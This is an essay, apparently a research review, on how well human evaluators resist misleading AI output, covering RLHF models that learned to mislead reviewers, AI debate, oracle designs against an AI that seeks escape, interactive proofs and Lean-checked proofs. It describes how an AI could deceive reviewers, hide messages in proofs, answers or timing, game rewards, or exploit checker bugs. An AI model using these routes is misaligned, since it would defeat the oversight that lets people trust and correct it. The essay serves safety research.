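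Yudkowsky accepts that the risk depends on the subject. MIRI's essay says a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at something as simple as tic-tac-toe, where the person can see every possibility. He and Barstad disagree about how many useful questions people can break into steps that are nearly as easy to judge. Barstad doesn't know how far this can go, but he points out that people may avoid formal reasoning mainly because it takes them so long, and an AI could do that work for them.

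## How well careful evaluators resist misleading AI output

Researchers can partly measure how well people judge an AI's arguments by showing them misleading output and counting how often they accept it. A careful evaluator may have several advantages over an ordinary reader: a warning that the output may be misleading, expertise, a reason to get the answer right, time, tools for checking, a second opinion, and the option to leave a question undecided. Experiments usually give every participant the same subset of these advantages, so they can measure how often people with that subset are still misled, but not how much each advantage helps.

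### Programmers and a model trained for approval

The experiment closest to the engineer's job is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged whether a model's programs were correct. They had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. They earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, and $1 for a wrong one. In another task, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a story was right. They saw the model's answer with its argument and could consult the story.

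Wen and colleagues compared each model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common kind of training that rewards a model for output people approve of. Evaluators approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after RLHF, but the answers were hardly more correct. The last column of the table covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

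| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Predicted verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The students approved about three in ten faulty programs before the model's training and five in ten after it. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the increase. But those programs were harder to read, and the faulty ones more often passed the few tests that the students thought of. On the stories, the trained models defended wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. In one case, evaluators were wrong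 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The result for programs, however, depends on the reward the researchers chose. In a pilot, evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward imitated what evaluators check, and a company with a large set of hidden tests could avoid much of the problem. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models misled people far less often.

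This is good evidence that time, money and tools together don't protect a reader from being misled, but weaker evidence about each one separately. The stories would take about fifteen minutes to read and the evaluators had three, while the correct answers came from people with unlimited time, so the reading result mostly concerns hurried evaluators. The programmers used nearly all of their ten minutes and might have done better with an hour. Nine of the ten made more errors after the training, but with so few people the result was only just statistically significant by the usual test.

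The experiment also had no group of senior programmers, so it can't show how much expertise helps. Some research on experts tests a different skill, which is recognising AI-written text. In one experiment covered by the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised it only 57% of the time. That skill matters for marking essays, but the engineer already knows that an AI wrote her report and needs to know whether it is right.

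Better tools might help evaluators, but the tools also have weaknesses. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), criticism written by AI has helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invent problems. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing on a model trained to win approval. A similar detector had been almost perfect at catching a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs.

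### Warnings, money and feedback

People quite often follow bad advice even when they know it may be wrong and believing it loses them money. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions, with a reward for accuracy. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a financial incentive to succeed. The persuader argued for the right answer on about half of the questions and for the wrong one on the rest. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

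| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% |
| A person argued for the right answer | 78.0% |
| A person argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% |

On these figures, Claude would have had to argue for the truth on at least 55% of the questions for people to do better with it than alone. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, people's accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 75.3% to 57.8%, when the model argued for wrong answers.

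Every quiz taker had the warning and the reward, so the experiment can't show how many more mistakes people would have made without them. Other research suggests that a warning helps a little. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) notes that labelling political arguments as AI-generated can make them less persuasive, though they still persuade people.

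Experience seems to protect people better than a general warning does. In the quiz, Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success in arguing for right answers didn't clearly fall. Some people stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, which suggests they had noticed that it was misleading them. After that, Claude's overall success with them dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%.

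People can learn from an adviser's errors only if they notice them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five questions with an AI assistant. The questions came from a set about science, logic and probability that people answering alone got right only 47% of the time. For some participants the assistant had always argued for the right answer, and for others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 48%.

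The quiz takers may have learned more easily because their questions were easier. They got 70% right on their own. The engineer is closer to the people who got no feedback. She may hear within days about a program that crashes, but a security hole can stay hidden for a year. The company could give her faster feedback by mixing in programs whose flaws it already knows and telling her afterwards how she did.

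An unreliable AI can still be useful to people who question it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat freely with an assistant that often made mistakes. On exam questions and questions about stories they had no time to read, people using the assistant scored about ten points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. But the assistant wasn't trying to mislead anyone, and the results come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group, who did better alone than the AI did.

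### Adding an opposing voice

A second opinion may be more useful if it comes from someone with a reason to disagree. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. The method relies on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

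Experiments usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges on questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar set-up with stronger AI debaters.

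Later experiments tested judges on real-world facts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on Covid-19 judge claims about the disease. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments. The table shows how often human judges were right.

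| Experiment | Who argued | Without help | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% before the adviser, 41% before the debate | 49% | 58% |

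Hearing both sides seems to help mainly by keeping people from abandoning correct answers. In the Covid-19 experiment, only 49% of people who started with the right answer kept it when a lone adviser argued against it. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of all sessions with a lone adviser, compared with 8.6% with a debate.

Carro and colleagues found that debate raised judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, but some of that gain could have come from confusion alone. The judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that merely confused them would have moved their score towards 50%. Their final score was somewhat better than guessing, but still too low to rely on in a setting such as a hospital.

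Debate has failed in several circumstances. In 2023, GPT-4 was a poor debater that often repeated quotations and rarely answered its opponent's points. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which short debates didn't help, and judges didn't consistently do better with debate than alone when the debaters had no information the judge lacked. In their own experiments, debate had mixed effects on weaker AI judges and made some less accurate. The best human results come from judges who couldn't see the evidence but could trust the quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

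This suggests that debate would work fairly well for the hospital software when one AI can point to a test the engineer can run, but would help less with a claim that nobody can check quickly.

Khan and colleagues also found that judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read a finished debate. If this holds more widely, the company could give the engineer a finished transcript with little loss of accuracy, and the debaters would learn nothing about her doubts while writing.

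A lone adviser is more likely to mislead a judge as it gets better at arguing. In the 2023 experiment, people arguing for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. When Khan and colleagues used an AI as the judge, making a single adviser more persuasive made the judge less accurate, but making debaters more persuasive made it more accurate. This result is encouraging for debate, although the debaters' only built-in advantage over the judge was that they had read the story.

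### Voting and leaving questions open

Other people can also provide a second opinion. Carro and colleagues had several people read a debate and combined their separate verdicts. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Giving more weight to confident people raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Discussing the verdicts did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A company with three reviewers should therefore probably collect their verdicts before they meet.

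Discussion can even make judgments worse when the reviewers are too alike. In panels of three copies of one AI model, when only one copy was right, it switched to the others' position 25.8% of the time. When only one was wrong, it switched 17.7% of the time. These rates were almost exactly reversed in panels of different models with different assigned personalities. This fits the worry that several reviewers with the same weaknesses provide little more protection than one.

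Letting judges leave a question open can prevent many mistakes, but it also discards correct verdicts. The judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues were right 88% of the time. They gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. For every 100 questions, ignoring the less confident verdicts would cut the wrong ones from twelve to about four, but would also discard about 27 correct ones. An engineer can accept that loss if delaying a program does little harm. But if the program is an update that fixes a dangerous fault in the old version, waiting may do more harm than a mistaken release.

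Confidence is a less reliable guide in other settings. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, roughly the most confident quarter of verdicts were right only 75% of the time. The programmers who judged the approval-trained model had little freedom to abstain, because the researchers had set the payments to discourage "unsure" answers.

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the debates with human debaters, Bowman (2023) says judges should settle a debate only when they have a fully satisfactory reason. He would accept many unsettled debates if the settled ones were right. But after months of practice at several hours a week, the judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions. Bowman was unsure whether training could remove such errors, since people may have blind spots that persist even when someone points them out repeatedly.

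### How care wears down

Even motivated people sometimes stop paying attention. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the human debates in which the judge chose wrongly, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, the judge had stopped after a single round, and in 8%, immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could reply. Each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score, which may have encouraged judges to stop early. They suggest making judges wait for one more round, a rule that is easy to apply and would also suit software reviews.

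Most of these judges were members of a university debating team who could log in when they liked, so they had less reason to skim than an engineer reading her fortieth report of the week. The quiz takers became harder to mislead over ten questions, but their adviser was often wrong, which kept them alert. People reading output from an AI that is nearly always right get much less practice at catching errors.

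Over-reliance can begin well before anyone is tired. Jones and colleagues found that people trusted the AI highly from the start, and their trust fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In one of their experiments, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. In another, with 123 students, an assistant that had been right on four questions in a row persuaded people of a false answer on the fifth at well above the chance rate, though only 24 people faced that situation. Trusting an adviser with a good record is reasonable, so an evaluator can be misled without being careless.

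Repeated use can also change the AI if the company trains the next version on the engineer's verdicts, because this rewards any report she accepts, whether or not it is accurate. One possible result is flattery, as in the GPT-4o update. Another is output that exploits evaluators' habits, like the faulty programs in the programming experiment that passed the evaluators' favourite tests.

Flattery may work too, but the evidence is mixed. Jones and colleagues found that it was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, while Frantzi and colleagues found no measurable link in their spoken conversations about feminism. Both findings are correlations. It would be safer to train the AI on whether its reports were correct, where the company can find that out, and not on the engineer's approval.

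### Practising against a manipulative AI

If evaluators learn mainly from mistakes they find out about, they might benefit from practising on an AI trying to fool them. *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) proposes training one AI, in a secure setting, to convince people of both true and false statements, when the researchers already know which are which. Another AI would study the conversations and describe the manipulative techniques in terms people can understand. The researchers would then teach evaluators to recognise those techniques and train a simpler AI to flag them.

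The company would release only the detector and a version of the model without the manipulation training. Repeating the process for each new generation might keep the detector more capable than the systems it monitors. Ideally, the exercise would use the evaluators' real work, because techniques that work in a software review may not appear in a history quiz, and the company would not tell evaluators which statements were part of the exercise.

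The plan seems worth trying because it would give evaluators the quick feedback that most of them lack. It is less clear that the detector would work. The one that Wen and colleagues tried failed on a model that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. Theirs used a different method, but a detector that learns from deliberate manipulation could fail on such a model too.

The proposal lists other weaknesses. The detector would miss some omissions, such as never saying anything good about a group. People might be unable to understand some techniques, and if powerful ones leaked, they could be misused before any defence was ready. The method might let people supervise systems trained with perhaps 100 times more effective compute than they could otherwise manage, but according to the proposal it won't scale to superintelligence.

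Existing experiments don't settle how people would fare against much stronger systems. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, more persuasive debaters made the AI judge more accurate. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a comparison of four games that test oversight, in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Debate did best for a given gap in ability. All of these results come from AI systems far weaker than a superintelligence and cover a narrow range of ability, so extending either trend to a superintelligence would be guesswork.

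## Narrow answers and machine-checked proofs as safer channels

An AI has few ways to mislead an evaluator who reads almost nothing it writes, but she may also get little useful work from it. Some designs limit the AI to choosing an answer from a short list, or set its reward so that it gains nothing by influencing its reader. Others use a program to check the AI's reasoning so that the reader doesn't have to.

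### Oracles that answer from a list

An oracle is an AI that people use only to answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) look for designs that would be safe even if the oracle were arbitrarily intelligent, got its highest reward by escaping from its computer, and had at least one possible answer that would lead somebody to release it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a list that people have drawn up in advance and believe to be harmless. Suppose the hospital program has 32 modules and there is time to inspect only two. The engineer asks which module most needs inspection, and the oracle names one, which takes five bits. She picks another at random, and a colleague inspects both without being told which one the oracle named, since they might look harder at that one. The oracle gets a reward if the module it named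 has more serious faults than the other. This adapts a method that Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest for choosing research projects, where people need a comparison to judge the oracle's choice.

This is a good question for the oracle because the faults are in the code whatever it answers. Stock prices are different. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an oracle that names the company whose shares will do best over the next week. If there are *n* companies and the one it names comes in at rank *r*, its reward is

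(*n* − *r*) / (*n* − 1).

An oracle asked which of five companies will perform best earns 1 for naming the best performer, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst. But if investors see the answer and buy the shares, the price may rise because the oracle named the company. This design works worst for questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, because the oracle then chooses the outcome instead of predicting it.

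The oracle must also maximize only the reward for its next answer. If it also counted later rewards, it could spread a plan over many answers, each harmless by itself. Using several oracles to get around the limit carries the same danger. If people trust messages of up to five bits but need one of 1,024 possible answers, they could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. But they would have checked only the 32 possible five-bit messages, not the 1,024 combinations, and each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second.

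### An oracle that gains nothing when people read its answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle can give longer answers because its safety comes from how it is rewarded. After each answer, a random device decides whether to hide it. Usually the answer isn't hidden, and the engineer reads it after the oracle has shut down without a reward. Occasionally, perhaps one time in a hundred, the device hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. A manipulative answer would gain the oracle nothing, because it can be rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

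If *E* is the event that the device hides the answer, the reward is

*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if *E* happens and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value and *o* is the oracle's answer. *S* is a proper scoring rule, a score that is highest on average when the oracle reports what it really expects. A common choice is −(*F* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>.

For the hospital software, *F* could be 1 if a full audit finds a serious security hole and 0 if it doesn't. If the oracle estimates a 30% chance of a hole, its average score would be −0.21 for answering 0.3, −0.25 for answering 0.5, and −0.30 for answering 0, which would reassure the engineer.

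The company has to carry out the audit whenever the device hides the answer, or the answer can't be scored. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the answers people read are only as good as the scoring of the hidden ones. The design therefore suits questions with a clear outcome that a machine can record. People can't use it to learn whether a medical treatment works unless somebody is prepared to test it.

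The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer, which may differ from what happens when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When investors saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6, the trained network predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accurate published predictions could answer 10.5, because publishing that prediction would raise the profit to 10.5.

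An oracle that ignores the effect of its answers has an advantage when people want a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that somebody who asks about future risks wants predictions that people can prevent from coming true. An oracle rewarded for ordinary accuracy might phrase a warning about a security hole so that nobody acts on it.

All this assumes an AI that pursues exactly the reward its designers intended. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, training is unlikely to produce an oracle that ignores every effect of its predictions, and nobody yet knows how to make such an oracle more likely. So the company can't make its existing AI trustworthy just by offering it the reward above.

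Long answers are also dangerous because even an oracle that works as intended can pass on manipulative text. In *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 in 2019 for good questions to ask the two oracles. One entry proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best future posts on an AI safety research forum, so that researchers could read them early. A commenter asked what would happen if another AI wrote some of those posts to manipulate people. An accurate prediction would then reproduce the manipulative text. A private forum would reduce the risk, and so would asking for a single probability, which leaves much less room for a harmful message.

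### A program that reads the proof

Yudkowsky describes an even narrower design in Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue between Alice and Bob. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways it could do harm, such as manipulating people, signalling through the time it takes to reply, or using a few bits to steer the world towards a hostile AI. Alice ends up with an AI that tries to prove theorems people have chosen in advance, using the standard axioms of set theory. A program checks each proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 otherwise, and nobody reads the proof itself. Bob agrees that this might work but calls it useless.

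Keeping the proof away from people matters because its writer can add unnecessary steps that spell out a message, and the checker will still accept the proof.

A bare "yes" from an AI could be false, and the engineer would have no way to tell. If the checker outputs 1, she can rely on the theorem as long as the checker is sound, meaning that no prover (here, the AI), however able, can get it to accept a false statement except with small probability. An output of 0 is much less informative, because the theorem may be false, the AI may have failed to find a proof, or it may have found one and withheld it.

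For some problems, a checker with little computing power can catch false claims by a prover with unlimited computing power by asking it questions. Suppose an AI claims that no renumbering of the terminals would turn one wiring diagram into another. With 30 terminals, there are about 10<sup>32</sup> ways to renumber a diagram, too many for the checker to try. Instead, the checker secretly picks one of the two diagrams at random, shuffles its numbers, shows the AI the result and asks which diagram it came from.

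If the diagrams are different, a sufficiently able AI can always tell which one was shuffled. If they are the same, the shuffled version could have come from either, so even a superintelligence can only guess. It would get through 20 rounds by luck about once in a million attempts. The test is sound only if the AI cannot see the checker's random choices.

This procedure is an interactive proof. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, an essay on using such proofs with an untrusted AI, explains that a fast checker with private randomness can verify the answer to any yes-or-no question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory. This holds even if the computation would take an impractically long time. Computer scientists write this result as IP = PSPACE. These questions include whether a given player wins under perfect play in generalised versions of many board games.

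The checker is powerful largely because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the AI gives the checker a false polynomial of degree 10, and the checker tests it at a point chosen at random from a billion, the checker will miss the error at most one time in 100 million. The full method turns a huge calculation into a chain of such polynomials and tests each one.

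An interactive proof can also extract a longer answer without giving the AI any choice about its content. Suppose the engineer wants an input that crashes the program. If the AI chose the input freely, it could hide a message in it. Instead, she can ask whether there is a 100-bit input that begins with 0 and crashes the program, then use each answer to choose the next question. If the AI has to prove every yes and every no, about a hundred questions will identify the numerically smallest 100-bit input that crashes the program. The questions alone determine which input she gets, so the AI can't use it to send her a message.

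These guarantees weaken when the calculation depends on human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper on interactive proofs for AI safety, notes that the classic results for a single prover don't carry over to calculations that consult people or the web. It gives new methods for some of these cases, for example when a small share of wrong answers from people wouldn't change the result. Such a method might suit a question like whether most nurses find a screen clear, but it seems less suited to security, where the verdict can depend on a single vulnerability.

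### What Lean checked in 2026

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows how this kind of checking works on a major result. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, concerns how waves focus and implies that even extremely strong focusing can last only a very short time. Yang (2026) reports in DoNews, a Chinese news site, that OpenAI's model found the proof on 18 October 2026 and that the company had a version the next day in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI also published the written proof, but readers don't have to find it persuasive to accept the theorem, because a computer can check the Lean version.

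Formal proofs used to take a lot of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Formal proofs can greatly reduce how much people have to read. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results with Lean proofs that the model had written. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, anyone checking that Lean proved the right things needs to read only twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

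People still have to judge whether each formal statement means what it should. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In the true theorem, *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> never equals *c*<sup>n</sup> for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that omits "positive" fails when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0.

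That mistake is harmless, because Lean won't accept a proof of a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the engineer wants a proof that the hospital program never shows an excessive dose for any valid patient record. If the definition of "valid" accidentally excludes every record, the statement is true of any program, and the AI can prove it easily.

Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Lean's main library. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 crucial lines of definitions. The best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that an AI proved it, since a badly garbled version would probably be false. This is reasonable evidence against accidental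 errors, but it is much weaker if the AI wrote the definitions and might mislead people deliberately.

A result may also come with Lean code that proves something else. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 results with Lean code. For about 38 of those results, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who heard only that the work "came with Lean" could easily assume so. The company's December 2026 papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture need similar care. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also conclude that there are infinitely many.

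A Lean proof also doesn't show that the prose published with it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't match its written proof. This doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the formal theorem is true, but an engineer can't treat a verified theorem as support for everything else in the AI's report.

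### Why "this system is safe" is hard to state

Mathematicians can define most of the terms in a conjecture exactly, but nobody has a comparable definition of "safe". An engineer could ask for a proof that a hospital program never displays a dose above a fixed maximum. Such a proof would be useful, but a dose below the maximum can still be wrong for a particular patient. If she adds a condition about the patient's weight, the program might still read the weight from someone else's record.

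She can keep adding conditions, but each one makes the statement longer and harder to check. Some depend on facts outside the program, such as how a tired nurse reads the screen, so she would need a mathematical model of the nurse. A proof about the model applies to the hospital only as far as the model is accurate. It is even harder to write a condition that an AI won't manipulate its users, because philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is.

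*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* says the main obstacle to using its method for AI safety is the lack of a mathematical definition of what people want. A commenter on *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* makes a similar point about software and adds that delegating the definition to an unfriendly AI seems especially hard. If the AI writes thousands of lines of definitions, the engineer is again reading a long text from a source she doesn't trust.

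### Splitting an argument into steps

Barstad hopes to bring some of the reliability of proofs to arguments that people can't fully formalise. In what he calls an argument network, an AI divides its case into small steps, each with stated assumptions and a conclusion. A reviewer judges only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions. For example, she might read that a function always returns a number larger than its input, and agree that its output for 7 must be larger than 7. Barstad would prefer that she not know the argument is about hospital software, so that her opinion of the final conclusion can't influence her.

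Reviewers could also approve a general rule of inference once and let a computer apply it many times. Barstad imagines programs that predict what reviewers would think of each step, so that people would need to read only a few. A scoring function would combine the predicted answers into a score for the whole argument. Researchers could test the predictions against reviewers' actual answers, but only by showing people some of the AI's text, which brings back part of the risk.

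Each step in a long argument has to be very reliable. If an argument has 100 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only 37%. The danger is greater if the AI looks for the kinds of step that reviewers tend to misjudge.

Barstad's test for rules of argument, in which AI systems argue for opposite conclusions, works here too, with a reward for high scores. For the hospital program, it has four possible results:

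| Argument for "safe" | Argument for "unsafe" | What people can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The rules have accepted a false conclusion |
| Passes | Fails | The program is safe, or the rules favour the wrong side |
| Fails | Passes | The program is unsafe, or the rules favour the wrong side |
| Fails | Fails | The arguments haven't settled the question |

If arguments for both conclusions pass, the rules can be fooled, because the program can't be both safe and unsafe. But if only one passes, its conclusion can still be false. Suppose the rules allow steps about test results but not about how an attacker might combine two harmless-looking functions. An AI could then use three hundred successful tests to build a high-scoring case that the program is safe, while the correct argument that it is unsafe would break the rules.

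Barstad would also have AI systems propose the scoring functions, and would reward functions that let few contradictions through. An AI could cheat by proposing a function that gives high scores only to conclusions it favors. To prevent this, he would let it build the function only from approved parts and would restrict which questions the function can include for reviewers. Reviewers could be asked whether a step is clear, for example, but not whether it concludes that the program is safe. He would also limit the length of the code to make cheating harder.

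People could check the rules further on questions with known answers. If the rules accepted no false conclusion in 300 such tests, the true error rate on similar questions would probably be below 1%. The hardest questions are unlikely to resemble the test questions, though, because nobody knows their answers. Barstad thinks the method might work only in fields with precise terms, such as mathematics and computer science. He designed it for future superhuman AI systems and offers no experiments, so the method is promising but untested.

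### What can go wrong with the checker

Even when a checking method is sound, the program that implements it can have a bug. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid and exploited a bug in Lean's core, according to Lean's developers, whose account skybrian relays in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers wrote a fix within an hour of the bug report.

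The release notes for Lean (2026) explain that a malicious program could have used the bug to get any theorem accepted, even by the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking dishonest proofs. The independent checker nanoda didn't have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Using several checkers therefore protects well against accidental errors, but less well against an AI that looks for a flaw in each. Six days earlier, Lean's developers had fixed another such bug, which a researcher had found with the help of an OpenAI model.

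Machine-checked proofs remain reliable in ordinary use despite these bugs, but the bugs matter more when the prover may be hostile. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, by Lean's creator Leo de Moura, treats the soundness of Lean's core as essential for AI safety because AI systems trained by trial and error will exploit any shortcut. Running the check also carries some risk. When Anthropic asked Xena's author, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he isolated the code on his computer because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

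An AI can also influence people by choosing which proofs to withhold. If they ask it for proofs of 20 theorems that it can prove, it can choose among about a million patterns of success and failure, which can affect what they ask next. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* calls this a potentially fatal problem. It suggests that people could commit in advance to a plan of questions, or stop using an AI that seems to be withholding proofs. To keep the AI from signaling through timing, they could release every result after the same delay and count any later proof as a failure.

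### Usefulness and competition

Bob's complaint that the provability oracle is useless now has a partial answer. Alice's suggestion that it could advance mathematics beyond what people would manage in two hundred years no longer looks far-fetched. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) report in *The Industrialization of Noise* that OpenAI claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in its October release alone, although they dispute the value of those papers.

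But Bob asks how this would make the world safer from AI. He says his team rarely knows exactly which theorem it needs, because most of its work is thinking up theorems. Alice suggests letting the AI propose them, and Bob objects that this would give the AI a rich channel again. The engineer has the same problem. A proof of the right statement about the hospital program could be very valuable, but she has to work out what that statement is.

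DeMillo and Lipton go further and argue that machine-checked results have little value until people have read, criticised and understood them. An oracle that discards its proofs would be even worse by their standard. Their objection is stronger for mathematicians, who often want to know why a theorem is true, than for an engineer who needs to know whether a program leaks patient records. But if the program does leak them, the engineer will need more than a one-bit answer to fix it.

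Accepting a machine-checked proof still requires trust in the checker. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He is right that most people can't inspect the checker themselves. Still, other people can examine it and rerun the proof, which is a better basis for trust than a report that merely sounds authoritative.

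Narrow channels are also hard to maintain when other developers accept more risk. Barstad's imaginary friend objects that even if one team asks its AI only multiplication questions, a less scrupulous team will eventually build an equally capable system. A commenter on *Contest* expects people to bend the rules for oracles to gain more power, for instance by asking for forecasts further ahead.

Faster formal proofs should reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. A company that once needed years to prove something about its software may now need days, so it loses less time to a rival that skips the proof. It still has to pay people to write the specification and check that it describes what the hospitals that use the software need. A rival can skip that work by having its AI explain in ordinary prose why the program is safe.
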